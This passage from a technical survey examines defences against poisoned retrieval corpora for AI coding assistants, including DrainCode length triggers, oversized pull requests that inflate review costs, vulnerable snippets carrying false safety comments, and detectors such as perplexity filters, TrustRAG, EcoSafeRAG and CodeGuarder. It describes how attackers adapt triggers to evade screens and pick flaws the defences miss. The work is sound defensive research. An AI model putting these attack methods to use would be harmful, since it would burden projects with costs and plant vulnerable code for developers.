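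With a poisoned corpus, the reputation score would have the same drawback as a ban, because developers who retrieved the poisoned entry would lose priority and get shorter answers on unrelated requests. A score for each corpus entry or tool would work better, but only the host can identify which entries went into a prompt. Zhang and colleagues noted in their March 2026 survey that defences made for agents remained largely unexplored.

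### Pull requests and spending limits in coding tools

Attackers can also impose costs through automatic code review. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, and some projects have an AI agent review each one without waiting for a maintainer's approval. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an outsider fills a pull request's description up to GitHub's length limit and asks for a very long response.

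The longest pull request description allowed, 65,536 characters, came to about 22,100 tokens. At Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 prices, reading it once costs $0.11 and a 32,000-token answer costs $0.80. The measured cost was higher, at $1.11, because the agent sent the conversation to the model several times. When the model refused to write the long answer, the project still paid $0.32 for input. Isbarov and colleagues therefore project that 100 such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111. They did not run a campaign of that size, and GitHub might slow one down.

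The two costs need different limits. An output cap of 4,000 tokens would reduce the output cost from 80 cents to 10 and the total to about 41 cents, but it would not reduce the cost of a refusal. To avoid the cost of a refusal, the host has to check the size of the description before the first call. The moderate prompt limit of 20,000 tokens would reject this description, but the growth rule would not catch it because the text is already in the first prompt. Isbarov and colleagues also propose a size check but did not test one, and they warn that it would reject some large legitimate contributions.

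Among the defences tested, removing the agent's access to risky commands did not prevent the extra computation, since the model still had to read the text and respond. Limiting automatic review to pull requests from trusted authors did prevent it, but this excludes new contributors, whose code may need review most.

Operators cannot count on tool providers to limit these costs. *Persistent Billable State* reports a full code review of 95 public repositories for servers and connections that link agents to tools. Only 17 enforced any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost. When the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of a widely used software kit for such connections replied that the host application is responsible for controlling what returns to the prompt.

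Some coding tools already let users limit an agent's turns or spending. In early 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code described a maximum number of turns and a maximum dollar amount for runs without a user present, as well as a spending limit for a whole workspace. The open-source agent SWE-agent had a default limit of $3 per task, which protected users who didn't set one themselves.

A limit on each run also does not stop an attacker from starting many runs. With a limit of $0.50 per review, 100 malicious pull requests could cost about $50. A monthly limit for the whole project would cap the total, but once an attacker used it up, honest contributors would get no automatic reviews until the next month. A project could reduce both problems by giving pull requests from unknown authors a small, separate daily budget, so that an attack could exhaust only that budget.

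## Screening a corpus for hidden triggers

Limits on output and spending act only after a poisoned entry has reached the prompt. A screener that removes the entry beforehand avoids the extra computation without cutting off legitimate work halfway. Wang and colleagues report that three detectors failed to find DrainCode's triggers reliably, even though the published examples are comments made of unrelated word fragments, which seem easy to spot. However, some of the reported figures contradict one another, and the tests left out two simple screens that might do better against this attack.

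### Three detectors on DrainCode's snippets

One detector is a perplexity filter, like the one that Zhou and colleagues tried against malicious tools. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A model that hesitates evenly between ten tokens at every step has a perplexity of 10. A string of random fragments should surprise the model and so score high.

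Wang and colleagues trained another detector on a model's internal states, which may differ between clean and poisoned snippets even when the snippets look alike. This detector is a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points. For the remaining detector, they fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small model pre-trained on source code, to label snippets as clean or poisoned.

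In the results below, precision is the share of flagged snippets that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned snippets that the detector flagged. Both depend on the threshold. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned snippet scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
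|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval | Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| RepoEval | SVM on internal states | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| RepoEval | CodeBERT | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Odex | Perplexity | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Odex | SVM on internal states | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Odex | CodeBERT | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Wang and colleagues argue that perplexity fails because a short trigger in a large block of normal code hardly changes the average. That would explain an AUC near 0.5, but the AUC on RepoEval was 0.41, which means that poisoned snippets tended to have lower perplexity than clean ones. A random trigger is unlikely to make code more predictable, so the poisoned snippets were probably more predictable to begin with, and this difference outweighed the trigger's effect.

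CodeBERT did best, but it processes at most 512 tokens, so it misses triggers further down a long file. Splitting the file into pieces would fix this but cause more false alarms, because each piece is another chance to flag a clean file.

### Figures that do not fit together

The paper also reports F1 scores, calculated from precision and recall as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For CodeBERT, this formula gives 0.63 on RepoEval and 0.56 on Odex, but the paper lists 0.56 and 0.63, so it appears to have swapped the two values. The apparent swap does not affect the conclusions.

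The SVM's results are a bigger problem. A badly chosen threshold is not enough to explain an accuracy of 0.37 alongside an AUC of 0.75, although it can lower accuracy even when a detector ranks snippets well.

Accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R* together fix the share of poisoned snippets in the test set. If that share is π, the detector misses π(1 − *R*) of all snippets and raises false alarms on π*R*(1 − *P*)/*P* of them. These errors add up to 1 − *A*, so

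π = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

For the SVM on RepoEval, this gives a test set that was 62% poisoned and a false positive rate of 45%. The detector therefore flagged a larger share of clean snippets (45%) than of poisoned ones (26%). AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, and this curve never falls as the threshold loosens. If recall was 26% at a false positive rate of 45%, the area can be at most 0.45 × 0.26 + 0.55 × 1, or about 0.67. The reported 0.75 exceeds this limit. On Odex, the same calculation allows at most 0.51, but the paper reports 0.71.

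So the AUC and the other figures cannot come from the same scores on the same test set. Reversed labels are one possible explanation, but only the raw scores could confirm it or rule it out. If Wang and colleagues swapped "clean" and "poisoned" when they computed the accuracy, the true accuracy would be 63% on RepoEval and 70% on Odex, and the classifier would be a good deal better than the paper concludes.

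CodeBERT's figures on Odex are possible but strange. They imply that it flagged 64% of clean snippets and 68% of poisoned ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. For the AUC to reach 0.78, a much stricter threshold would have to catch nearly as many triggers with very few false alarms. If so, the paper reports results for a good detector at a very poor threshold. That seems unlikely, but it is easy to check, and a defender who wanted to use CodeBERT should look at the whole curve before rejecting it.

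### What the best detector would do to a whole corpus

About half of the snippets in the test were poisoned, but very few would be in a real corpus. If the test set was exactly balanced, CodeBERT's precision of 0.59 and recall of 0.68 on RepoEval imply that it wrongly flagged 47% of clean snippets. Its accuracy suggests that 48% of the set was poisoned and that the false positive rate was 44%, so the assumption of balance is nearly right.

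Suppose a corpus has 12,053 clean entries and 85 poisoned ones. At these rates, the detector catches 0.68 × 85, or 58, of the poisoned entries and misses 27. It also flags 0.47 × 12,053, or about 5,700, clean entries (about 5,200 at the lower rate). Only 1% of its flags are correct. Reviewing each flagged entry for two minutes would take about 190 hours. Deleting them all would remove nearly half of the corpus and still leave 27 poisoned entries in it. The false positive rate would have to fall below 0.5% for even half of the flags to be correct at the same recall.

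Missed entries are a bigger problem than the detector's recall suggests, because the attack needs only one poisoned sample to reach the prompt. Wang and colleagues insert one to three such samples per expected request. If the detector catches each sample with a probability of 0.68, independently of the others, then when there are three it catches them all only 31% of the time.

### Perplexity over short windows

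A trigger that disappears in the average over a whole snippet can be easier to detect in the average over a shorter window. In an invented example, a 500-token snippet contains a 20-token trigger, and the average surprise (−ln *p*) is 9 for the trigger's tokens and 1 for the rest. The trigger raises the snippet's average from 1 to 1.32 and its perplexity from 2.7 to 3.7, but two clean files could easily differ by that much. A 20-token window that covers the trigger exactly has a perplexity of about 8,100. If the windows start every ten tokens, one of them always covers at least 15 tokens of the trigger, and its perplexity is at least about 1,100.

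Windowed perplexity screening adds almost no compute to ordinary perplexity screening. Both require one model pass over each entry, and they differ only in how they average the token scores.

False alarms are the harder part, because clean code contains many short stretches that no model can predict, such as hashes, encoded images, test data and keys. They also add up across the many windows in a file. If 0.1% of clean windows exceed the threshold and each file has 50 windows, about 5% of clean files would be flagged, or roughly 590 in the corpus above, which is still a tenth of CodeBERT's false alarms. A screener could reduce false alarms by scoring only comments and text strings, where long runs of nonsense are rarer than in data.

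There seems to be no published test of short windows on DrainCode's triggers. RAGuard filters fragments by perplexity. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, describes its effectiveness on technical corpora as limited but gives no figures.

An adaptive attacker would look for a trigger that reads more naturally. Thornton's attack on a question-answering corpus shows that a gradient search can succeed while keeping each document's perplexity below 100, not far above the 50 to 80 he gives as typical of technical documentation. But that limit applied to whole documents, and a limit on every short window would leave the search far fewer options. It is an open question whether a fluent trigger could still suppress the end-of-sequence token as strongly as DrainCode's does.

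### Removing comments

Since the published example triggers sit in comments, a defender could delete all comments before the code reaches the model, a defence Wang and colleagues did not try. A parser can remove them in milliseconds, with no threshold to set and no false positives in the usual sense.

Stripping comments removes information that both the retriever and the model can use, such as what a function expects, which units it uses and why an odd line is there. An operator could keep comments in the search index and strip them only from the prompt text, so that retrieval would work as before. Comparing Pass@1 with and without comments on a clean corpus would show how much stripping them hurts the model's performance.

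Removing comments might completely stop the published attack on RepoEval. It would do little against the same attack on Odex, because that corpus consists of library documentation, which is mostly prose and has no comments to remove. DrainCode increased energy use the most on Odex.

If a defence removes only comments, an adaptive attacker would move the trigger elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say that it can go at any position, and an unused string can hold nearly the same characters as a comment. In Python, a function's docstring is also a string, so a parser that removes only comments leaves it in place. Stripping unused strings as well would push the attacker towards variable names, where the language allows fewer characters and the search might find weaker triggers. Stripping comments and strings does not remove entries whose code is itself harmful.

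A screener could also test how an entry affects a model's output. It would invent a likely request for each entry, as DrainCode's attacker does, generate an answer with and without the entry in the prompt, and flag for inspection any entry that pushes the answer to the length cap. At 3,350 joules per run, the figure for a clean RepoEval task, testing the 12,138 entries above would use only about 23 kilowatt-hours. Testing the 1.7 million files behind RepoEval would use about 3,200. DrainCode lost most of its effect on RepoEval when the attacker's guess at the request was blank, so if the screener guesses badly, a trigger may make the answer only slightly longer. The screener should also use the same model as the assistant, because a trigger lengthens other models' answers less.

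### General defences in the RSB benchmark

Researchers have tested many more defences on question answering than on code. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests seven defences against 13 attacks in a benchmark called RSB. The attacks make the model either give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker or refuse to answer. The table shows the attack success rate for three of them on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia as the corpus.

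| Poisoned text | No defence | Perplexity | Vector length | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a false answer | 62% | 60% | 61% | 31% | 5% |
| Orders the model to give a false answer | 94% | 94% | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Contains an optimised trigger and orders a refusal | 99% | 100% | 100% | 49% | 2% |

The perplexity filter had almost no effect, missing 94% to 100% of the poisoned texts in the first two attacks in the table. It raised no false alarms on this dataset, whereas the figures from the DrainCode test imply that perplexity flagged over 80% of clean snippets there. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the filter's poor performance to the variety of the corpus, whose texts come from many sources and have no common normal range of perplexity. Code is at least as varied, since one repository can hold several languages, generated files and configuration data.

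The optimised trigger is the one most similar to DrainCode's. The filter did much better against it on the other four original datasets, catching every poisoned text and flagging at most 7% of clean ones. The poisoned texts contain only the trigger and a short instruction, so there is no long stretch of normal text to hide the trigger. This result gives some support for short windows. The model still refused to answer 40% to 86% of the questions, possibly because this attack also needs the trigger in the user's question, where it can disrupt the model even without poisoned text in the corpus.

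The vector-length filter looks for texts with unusually long embeddings. A long embedding helps an attacker when the retriever compares embeddings by dot product, but RSB's default retriever uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. DrainCode's retriever was BM25, which doesn't use embeddings, so the filter would have nothing to measure.

RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved text separately, then combines the answers by their shared keywords. That makes sense for a date or a name, but there is no obvious way to merge five versions of a function by keyword. It could also make an energy-latency attack worse, because the host would make one call per snippet and each poisoned snippet could run its own call up to the cap.

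TrustRAG did best. It groups the retrieved texts by similarity, removes suspiciously tight groups, and then lets the model use its own knowledge alongside what remains. However, on RSB's enlarged datasets, which have 5 or 30 extra correct texts per question, it flagged between 46% and 100% of clean texts. On the larger version of Natural Questions, accuracy under attack was about 70%, compared with 98% for an undefended system without an attack. The extra texts all came from one language model and began with the question, so they resembled one another. Good code examples also resemble one another, because developers copy functions and keep several versions of a file, so TrustRAG might well discard them too.

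Those extra texts were a fair defence by themselves. With five of them per question and no filter, the success rate of the direct order fell from 94% to 16%, partly because they pushed poisoned texts out of the top results and partly because they outnumbered and contradicted the ones that remained. Pushing poisoned texts out of the results could also work for code, but contradicting them probably would not, because a DrainCode trigger contains no claim that a correct snippet could contradict.

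### Sentences, clusters and bait in EcoSafeRAG

Clustering is also weak against an attacker who plants a single text, because there is no cluster to find. In *EcoSafeRAG*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested TrustRAG's filtering stage against poisoned texts that tell the model to give a false answer. The attack succeeded at most 11% of the time with five poisoned texts per question, but 58% to 86% of the time with one. This matters for code because the attackers that Gadey and colleagues assume plant at most one entry per task.

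EcoSafeRAG splits the retrieved documents into sentences and keeps those close to the question as candidates. It then compares the sentences surrounding each candidate, on the assumption that poisoned documents follow templates and resemble one another more than genuine ones do. A single poisoned text has no others to cluster with, so EcoSafeRAG adds bait, which consists of made-up examples of known manipulation styles, each repeated four times. It removes whatever clusters with the bait, along with sets of candidates that look too uniform. In one test with a single poisoned text, the bait reduced the attack success rate from 35% to 0%.

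In tests of EcoSafeRAG across three datasets, three models and three kinds of attack, no attack succeeded more than 3% of the time. Accuracy without an attack rose by 5 to 24 percentage points, because the model no longer received irrelevant sentences. Input shrank by 48% to 80%, and answers took about 1.2 times as long. These results are much better than TrustRAG's, but RSB did not include EcoSafeRAG, so they come from the developers' own tests, which used 100 questions per dataset.

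Several of EcoSafeRAG's assumptions fail for code. The lines of a program depend on one another, so removing the less relevant lines of a function usually breaks it. EcoSafeRAG also discards any sentence nearly identical to the question, since poisoned texts often repeat the question to get retrieved. Only 10 of about 110,000 clean texts met this criterion, but in code completion the most useful snippet may be an existing function with nearly the same name and arguments as the unfinished one. The check for templates would miss DrainCode because its triggers sit inside genuine snippets, and the surrounding code is as varied as the rest of the corpus.

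Judging small pieces of text separately could carry over to code assistants. Yao and colleagues also tested gradient-optimised strings, which had no effect once the documents were split into sentences, partly because the nonsense had little to do with the question and dropped out of the ranking. A code assistant could treat each comment as a separate piece and keep it only if it relates to the request, which would be a milder measure than removing all comments.

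Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the bait relies on known attacks and needs updating as attacks change. They did not test an attacker who knew the bait and tried to evade it.

### Mixed retrieval and an attacker who adapts

Thornton tested an attacker who adapts, but against a retriever, not a screener. His defence combines BM25 with embedding search. A poisoned text tuned to be close to a question in embedding space may share few exact words with it, in which case BM25 lowers the text's rank.

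The attack uses a pair of documents, and both must rank in the top five results for the target question. They must also stay out of the results for most harmless questions, or someone might notice them. The corpus was Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for security specialists.

| Attack tuned for | Retriever | Both documents retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Embeddings only | 38% | 6% |
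| Embeddings | Any of three mixtures | 0% | 0% |
| Both methods | 70% embeddings, 30% BM25 | 100% | 20% |
| Both methods | 50% embeddings, 50% BM25 | 100% | 36% |
| Both methods | 30% embeddings, 70% BM25 | 100% | 44% |

The attacker's overall success rate rose from 6% against plain embedding search to between 20% and 44% against the mixture. Thornton summarises this as a drop from 38%, but that figure counts retrieval alone. The rise does not prove that mixing makes things worse, because Thornton ran the adapted attack on a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941, which leaves fewer competitors for the top places, and did not run it against embedding search alone. Still, the results give little reason to expect a mixture to offer much protection once the attacker knows about it. His advice to give embeddings at most half of the weight also favours the settings where the adapted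 attack did best.

In an earlier attempt to adapt, Thornton added keywords to the poisoned documents in 25 configurations, but none got both documents retrieved. The defence would have looked robust if he had stopped there. *Joint-GCG*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, also improved results by tuning poisoned text for the retriever and the answering model together. Its success rates were 5% higher on average than those of earlier attacks, and up to 25% higher. DrainCode's attacker doesn't need these methods, because a genuine snippet with a trigger added already ranks well.

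Thornton's tests of detectors are more relevant to code. He ran the same methods on the security site and on Wikipedia articles. A detector that looks for rare words reached an F1 score of 0.40 on Wikipedia but 0.01 on the security site, where words like "bypass" and "injection" are common. The most consistent method compared how often a document is retrieved for sensitive questions and for harmless ones. At a setting that flags one clean document in 10,000, it caught 67% of the poisoned documents on Wikipedia but only 17% on the security site. A code corpus is probably more like the security site, since odd strings and security terms are normal in code. This method would also be of little use against DrainCode, whose poisoned snippets answer the same ordinary requests as the clean originals.

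There is no comparable test of DrainCode's triggers in which the attacker knows the detector. Wang and colleagues optimised the triggers without considering any of the three detectors, which still did badly. An attacker with a copy of the SVM or of CodeBERT could add its score to the trigger search, as with CodeFast's classifier. Comment removal and a strict limit on short windows would at least restrict where the trigger can go and what it can look like, which a classifier's score does not guarantee.

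## Adding security guidance against vulnerable retrieved code: CodeGuarder and CodePoisonRAG

Corpus screens that look for out-of-place text can miss a poisoned snippet, because it can be ordinary code with one missing check. Cost monitors also miss this attack, because the finished code has a normal length. The CodeGuarder defence leaves such snippets in the prompt and adds advice on avoiding known security flaws. In its developers' tests, it cut the number of insecure programs by about a third. In a later test with snippets written to carry a particular flaw, the attack still succeeded in 40% to 71% of attempts.

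### Known vulnerable code in the corpus

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, measured how often a model reproduces flaws from retrieved code. They took 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from ReposVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. The clean corpus contained the fixed versions, and the attacker added vulnerable ones. Each request described one of these functions, so a good retriever could give the model a secure solution to copy.

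In one scenario, the attacker can predict the request, for instance from a project's public list of planned features, and adds to the corpus the vulnerable functions that most resemble that request. In the other, the attacker does not know what developers will ask, so the attacker groups similar functions in the corpus and adds vulnerable code that resembles the most typical members of each group.

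When the attacker knew the request and added one vulnerable function, the share of CodeLlama-13B's output that was vulnerable rose from 29% to 48% with embedding search. The paper's headline figure is this 48%, which includes the 29% that was vulnerable without any attack. The other three models rose by 16 to 19 percentage points. These results required a separate function chosen for each request, rather than a single entry for all requests. Adding nine functions per request raised CodeLlama's figure only slightly more, to 53%.

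With BM25, the same attack raised CodeLlama's figure from 27% to 33%. This only weakly supports keyword search as a defence, because BM25 retrieved poorly, ranking the right function first for 14% of requests, compared with 79% for embedding search. The attacker had also chosen the vulnerable functions with an embedding model, and could instead have picked ones that share more words with the request.

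An attacker who does not know the requests has to add far more code. Vulnerable functions equal to 20% of the corpus raised CodeLlama's figure to 36% with embedding search. The attacker had to add 9,642 functions for about 35% of the retrieved examples to be vulnerable. An attacker who knew the request reached 38% by adding one function.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged whether each output was vulnerable. Lin and colleagues checked this judge on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 72% to 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 12% to 19% of the fixed ones. These errors make an attack look weaker than it is. If the judge catches 75% of vulnerable outputs and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, a measured rise from 29% to 48% in the share of vulnerable outputs corresponds to a true rise from about 23% to 55%.

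Lin and colleagues suggest that a retriever could pick the second-best match, or choose at random among several good ones, but they did not test this. An attacker could respond by adding several similar functions. Developers would also get less relevant examples on every request, including the great majority that are not attacked.

### How CodeGuarder chooses its advice

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same team, presents CodeGuarder. Before any requests arrive, a language model reads each vulnerability in ReposVul together with its fix and official description. It then describes what the function does, what causes the flaw and how to repair it, with code examples for the cause and the repair. This produced 15,087 pieces of advice. CodeGuarder indexes them by what the function does, because a developer's request describes a task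 and rarely mentions a flaw.

CodeGuarder uses a language model to split each request into smaller tasks, such as allocating memory and copying a string. For each task, it uses embedding search to find the two closest pieces of security advice. It estimates how risky the task is by adding up weights for the flaws covered by the advice found for it. The weights come from an earlier count of flaws in code written by language models. Null-pointer errors, where a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, have a weight of 0.40, and flaws missing from the count have a weight of 0.01. CodeGuarder adds the advice for the five riskiest tasks to the prompt.

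If *Q* is the request, *E* the retrieved code, *q*ᵢ a small task and *S*ᵢ its advice, the new prompt is

*P* = *Q* + *E* + (*q*₁ + *S*₁) + … + (*q*₅ + *S*₅).

CodeGuarder leaves the retrieved code *E* in the prompt, so it depends on the model to notice that the advice contradicts the example and to follow the advice. In one case from the paper, the retrieved C function writes text into a buffer without limiting the text's length. When the prompt included advice against that function, GPT-4o wrote the same feature with a length limit.

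Splitting the request matters more than the weighting step. On a clean corpus, the share of secure programs from DeepSeek-V3 fell from 76% to 69% without splitting. Removing only the weighting step lowered it to 74%.

### Results with and without poisoning

Lin and colleagues tested CodeGuarder with four models on CyberSecEval, a benchmark of 1,916 coding tasks. The table gives averages over the four models and four programming languages. The last column shows the net fall in the number of insecure programs.

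| Corpus | Secure without CodeGuarder | Secure with CodeGuarder | Fall in insecure programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% | 31% |
| Five vulnerable functions added per request | 50.6% | 66.5% | 32% |
| Attacker does not know the requests, adds 10% | 60.1% | 73.2% | 33% |

The paper reports these gains as relative increases of 20%, 32% and 22% in the share of secure programs. The gain is largest under the targeted attack mainly because the starting share was lower there. Measured by how much it reduced insecure programs, CodeGuarder did about equally well in all three settings, so it seems to improve security in general, with no special effect against poisoning. Under the targeted attack, a third of the programs were still insecure.

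The third setting hardly tests resistance to poisoning, since the attack lowered the share of secure programs by less than one percentage point. The targeted attack lowered that share by ten points without CodeGuarder and by about seven with it.

The generated code still did what was requested. Pass@1 rose by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points for every model on two standard programming benchmarks without poisoned examples.

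The security figures depend on a detector that searches the code for known insecure patterns and counts a program as secure if none match. Lin and colleagues cite a precision of 96% for the detector, but precision does not measure how many flaws it misses. Advice that names a dangerous function may lead the model to avoid the pattern and leave another flaw in place. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used alerts from pattern-matching tools to guide a model. On one benchmark, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security judge confirmed a significant gain in only two. CodeGuarder's advice does not come from its detector, so the detector may overstate the gain by less.

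The benefit also varied greatly between flaws. With DeepSeek-V3, averaged over the three settings, CodeGuarder prevented 89% of one class of memory errors and 44% of command injections, in which an outsider's input runs as a system command. It prevented only 8% of path traversals, which let a visitor download files from outside the intended folder. The weights in the risk ranking can't fully explain these differences, because path traversal and command injection both have the lowest weight.

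### CodePoisonRAG's altered snippets

An attacker who relies on existing vulnerable code may not find any that fits the task. In CodePoisonRAG, Gadey and colleagues instead modify secure functions to make them vulnerable. They made 85 snippets this way, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten types of weakness, and added them to the 12,053 fixed functions from ReposVul.

One snippet implements the log-file download described earlier. The secure version passes the requested file name through a check, joins the result to the folder's path and reads the file. The attacker changes only the check, replacing it with a standard function that removes spaces from the ends of the name. A visitor can now supply a name that leads out of the folder. The attacker then claims in a comment that the code validates all file paths.

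The assistant placed the three best-ranked snippets in the prompt. Without a defence, all 85 altered snippets ranked in the top three for their matching requests. The table shows how often the finished code contained the chosen weakness.

| Model | No defence | CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 79 of 85 (0.93) | 60 of 85 (0.71) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 51 of 85 (0.60) |
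| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 34 of 85 (0.40) |

CodeGuarder halved the attack's success on Qwen but reduced it by only about a quarter on the two models specialised in code. CodeGuarder does not filter retrieved code, so 84 of the 85 altered snippets still reached CodeLlama's prompt. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models sometimes add a superficial check but keep the flaw. All three models are small. The two largest models in Lin and colleagues' tests gained the most from the guidance, so a current frontier model might resist the attack better, but there seems to be no published test of one.

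Some of these flaws would have appeared without the poisoning. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the altered snippets with their secure originals, CodeLlama still produced the chosen weakness in 25 of 85 cases. Poisoning therefore accounts for about 54 of the 79 successes. With CodeGuarder, the total was 60, still 35 more than with clean snippets. A run with both clean snippets and CodeGuarder would show how many of those 60 come from the attack, but the paper does not include one.

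The conditions may even have favoured the defence. Lin and colleagues took their vulnerable code from a different dataset than their advice, because an overlap would make poisoning easier to counter. Gadey and colleagues made their snippets from functions in ReposVul, which is also the source of CodeGuarder's original advice. If they kept that advice, it could have included repairs for the functions they altered.

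### False comments, reworded requests and cost

The false safety comments contributed little. The attack on CodeLlama succeeded in 77 of 85 cases without them and 79 with them, and the whole difference was in SQL injection, where an outsider's input changes a database query. Removing comments from retrieved code, which might stop DrainCode's published triggers, would therefore barely affect this attack. The comments could matter more when CodeGuarder is on, since they falsely describe the code as already following its advice, but Gadey and colleagues removed them only in tests without CodeGuarder.

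Rewording the requests did not help either. All 85 snippets still reached the prompt, and the attack succeeded 78 times. The attack depends more on the task than on the wording. The assistant also retrieved an altered snippet for 8 of 50 coding tasks unrelated to the attacker's targets, and 6 of those 8 answers contained the weakness.

CodeGuarder raised the mean number of tokens from 1,238 to 2,236 and the mean time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. Its security advice lengthens the prompt, and the answers grew from 472 to 1,437 characters. An operator who also caps output length should measure normal answer lengths with the advice in place, because a cap based on answers generated without it could cut off the added checks.

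Shi and Zhang (2026), in *RESCUE*, try to make the advice shorter and more relevant. Their system condenses security documents into general guidelines and brief code examples, then searches from the general to the specific. It raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure by an average of 4.8 points. *RESCUE* addresses insecure code that models write on their own, and resisting a bad example in the prompt may be harder.

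Security advice can also be given after the model has generated code. SOSECURE, described in *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (2026), looks up Stack Overflow discussions related to the generated program and asks the model to revise it. This lets the advice address the code the model wrote. But the discussions can be outdated, and since anyone can post on Stack Overflow, an attacker could try to poison the advice. CodeGuarder's advice comes from public vulnerability records, which are harder to fake but are still an outside source.

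An attacker who knew about CodeGuarder could choose flaws that it handles badly, such as path traversal, or write a snippet that appears to follow its security advice. For example, the altered download function could remove a few suspicious characters from the file name, which looks like a safety check but still allows access to files outside the folder.

### Judging 85 answers

Gadey and colleagues used another language model, GLM-5.1, to judge whether each answer contained the chosen weakness. They told it which weakness to look for and to report a flaw only if it could trace unsafe input to the dangerous operation. They used a second model to judge Qwen's answers and did not report a human check of either model's verdicts.

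| Judge of Qwen's answers | No defence | CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The two judges give different success rates for the attack, but both show CodeGuarder lowering the rate by about 0.4, so the reduction is better established than the rates. The second judge found the weakness in every undefended answer, which suggests that it flags too readily.

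A judge can be quite reliable when given specific evidence to look for. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge compared reported flaws with known vulnerabilities, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 cases. Gadey and colleagues' judge had the harder task of finding the flaw in new code.

The combined results cover enough snippets to show that CodeGuarder helps, but each single weakness was tested on only five or ten, too few to show whether it helps against that weakness. For path traversal, the attack's successes out of ten attempts fell from 10 to 8 on CodeLlama, from 10 to 9 on DeepSeek-Coder and from 7 to 2 on Qwen. Eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%.

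### Static analysis of corpus entries

A static analyser examines code without running it and flags patterns that often indicate a flaw. An operator could run one over the corpus and remove whatever it flags. The analyser looks for the flaw itself, unlike a perplexity filter, so it could in principle find an altered snippet that reads naturally.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) tested two widely used static analysers on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Human reviewers found the targeted flaw in 39% of the programs. The false positive rates below follow from the paper's precision and recall. The last two columns apply the recall and false positive rates to a corpus with 85 poisoned and 12,053 clean entries.

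| Analyser | Flaws caught | False positive rate | Poisoned entries caught | Clean entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 46 | 3,800 |
| CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 29 | 1,300 |
| Both agree | 30% | 6% | 25 | 730 |

Even if the operator removes only the entries that both analysers flag, about 97% of the removed entries are clean, and 60 poisoned ones remain. These estimates are rough because the reviewers looked for only one type of flaw in each program, so some false alarms may be real flaws of another type. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. CodeQL's precision and recall imply that it agreed with the reviewers on 68% of programs, but the paper gives 61%.

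*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports better results, with a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep in a manual audit. However, their precision would be far lower in a corpus where fewer than 1% of entries are poisoned. The audit also covered only flagged code, so it does not show how many flaws the analysers missed.

Analysers probably work much better on some altered snippets than on others. In one of the C examples, the attacker replaces a function that limits the length of its output with one that does not, and a simple rule can distinguish the two. In the log-file example, the secure version calls a check that the project defines elsewhere. An analyser given only the snippet cannot determine whether this check works, so it may flag both versions or neither.

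A language model could review the alarms. In *QASecClaw* (2026), this step cut the false alarms on 2,740 Java test cases from 560 to 64 but lowered recall by 3.1%. However, a reviewing model also reads comments that falsely claim the code is safe. *ALIBI* (2026), which attacks such reviewers through comments, proposes that reviewers should never let a claim they cannot verify outweigh a flaw visible in the code.

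An operator could also look for pairs of entries that are nearly identical except that one lacks a check, which would not require a general rule about what makes code secure. Gadey and colleagues' snippets came from the same dataset as the clean corpus, so the secure originals were probably in that corpus too. There seems to be no published test of this approach, and an attacker could avoid detection by rewriting the function more thoroughly or by starting from code outside the corpus.

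### Static analysis of generated code

Scanning the finished program takes less work than scanning the corpus because there is only one program to check, and a false alarm does not remove an entry from the corpus. Lunghi and colleagues compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit, an analyser for Python, with separate security checks on three benchmarks. The table shows their results for working programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with false positive rates calculated from the published shares.

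| Benchmark | Separate security check | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
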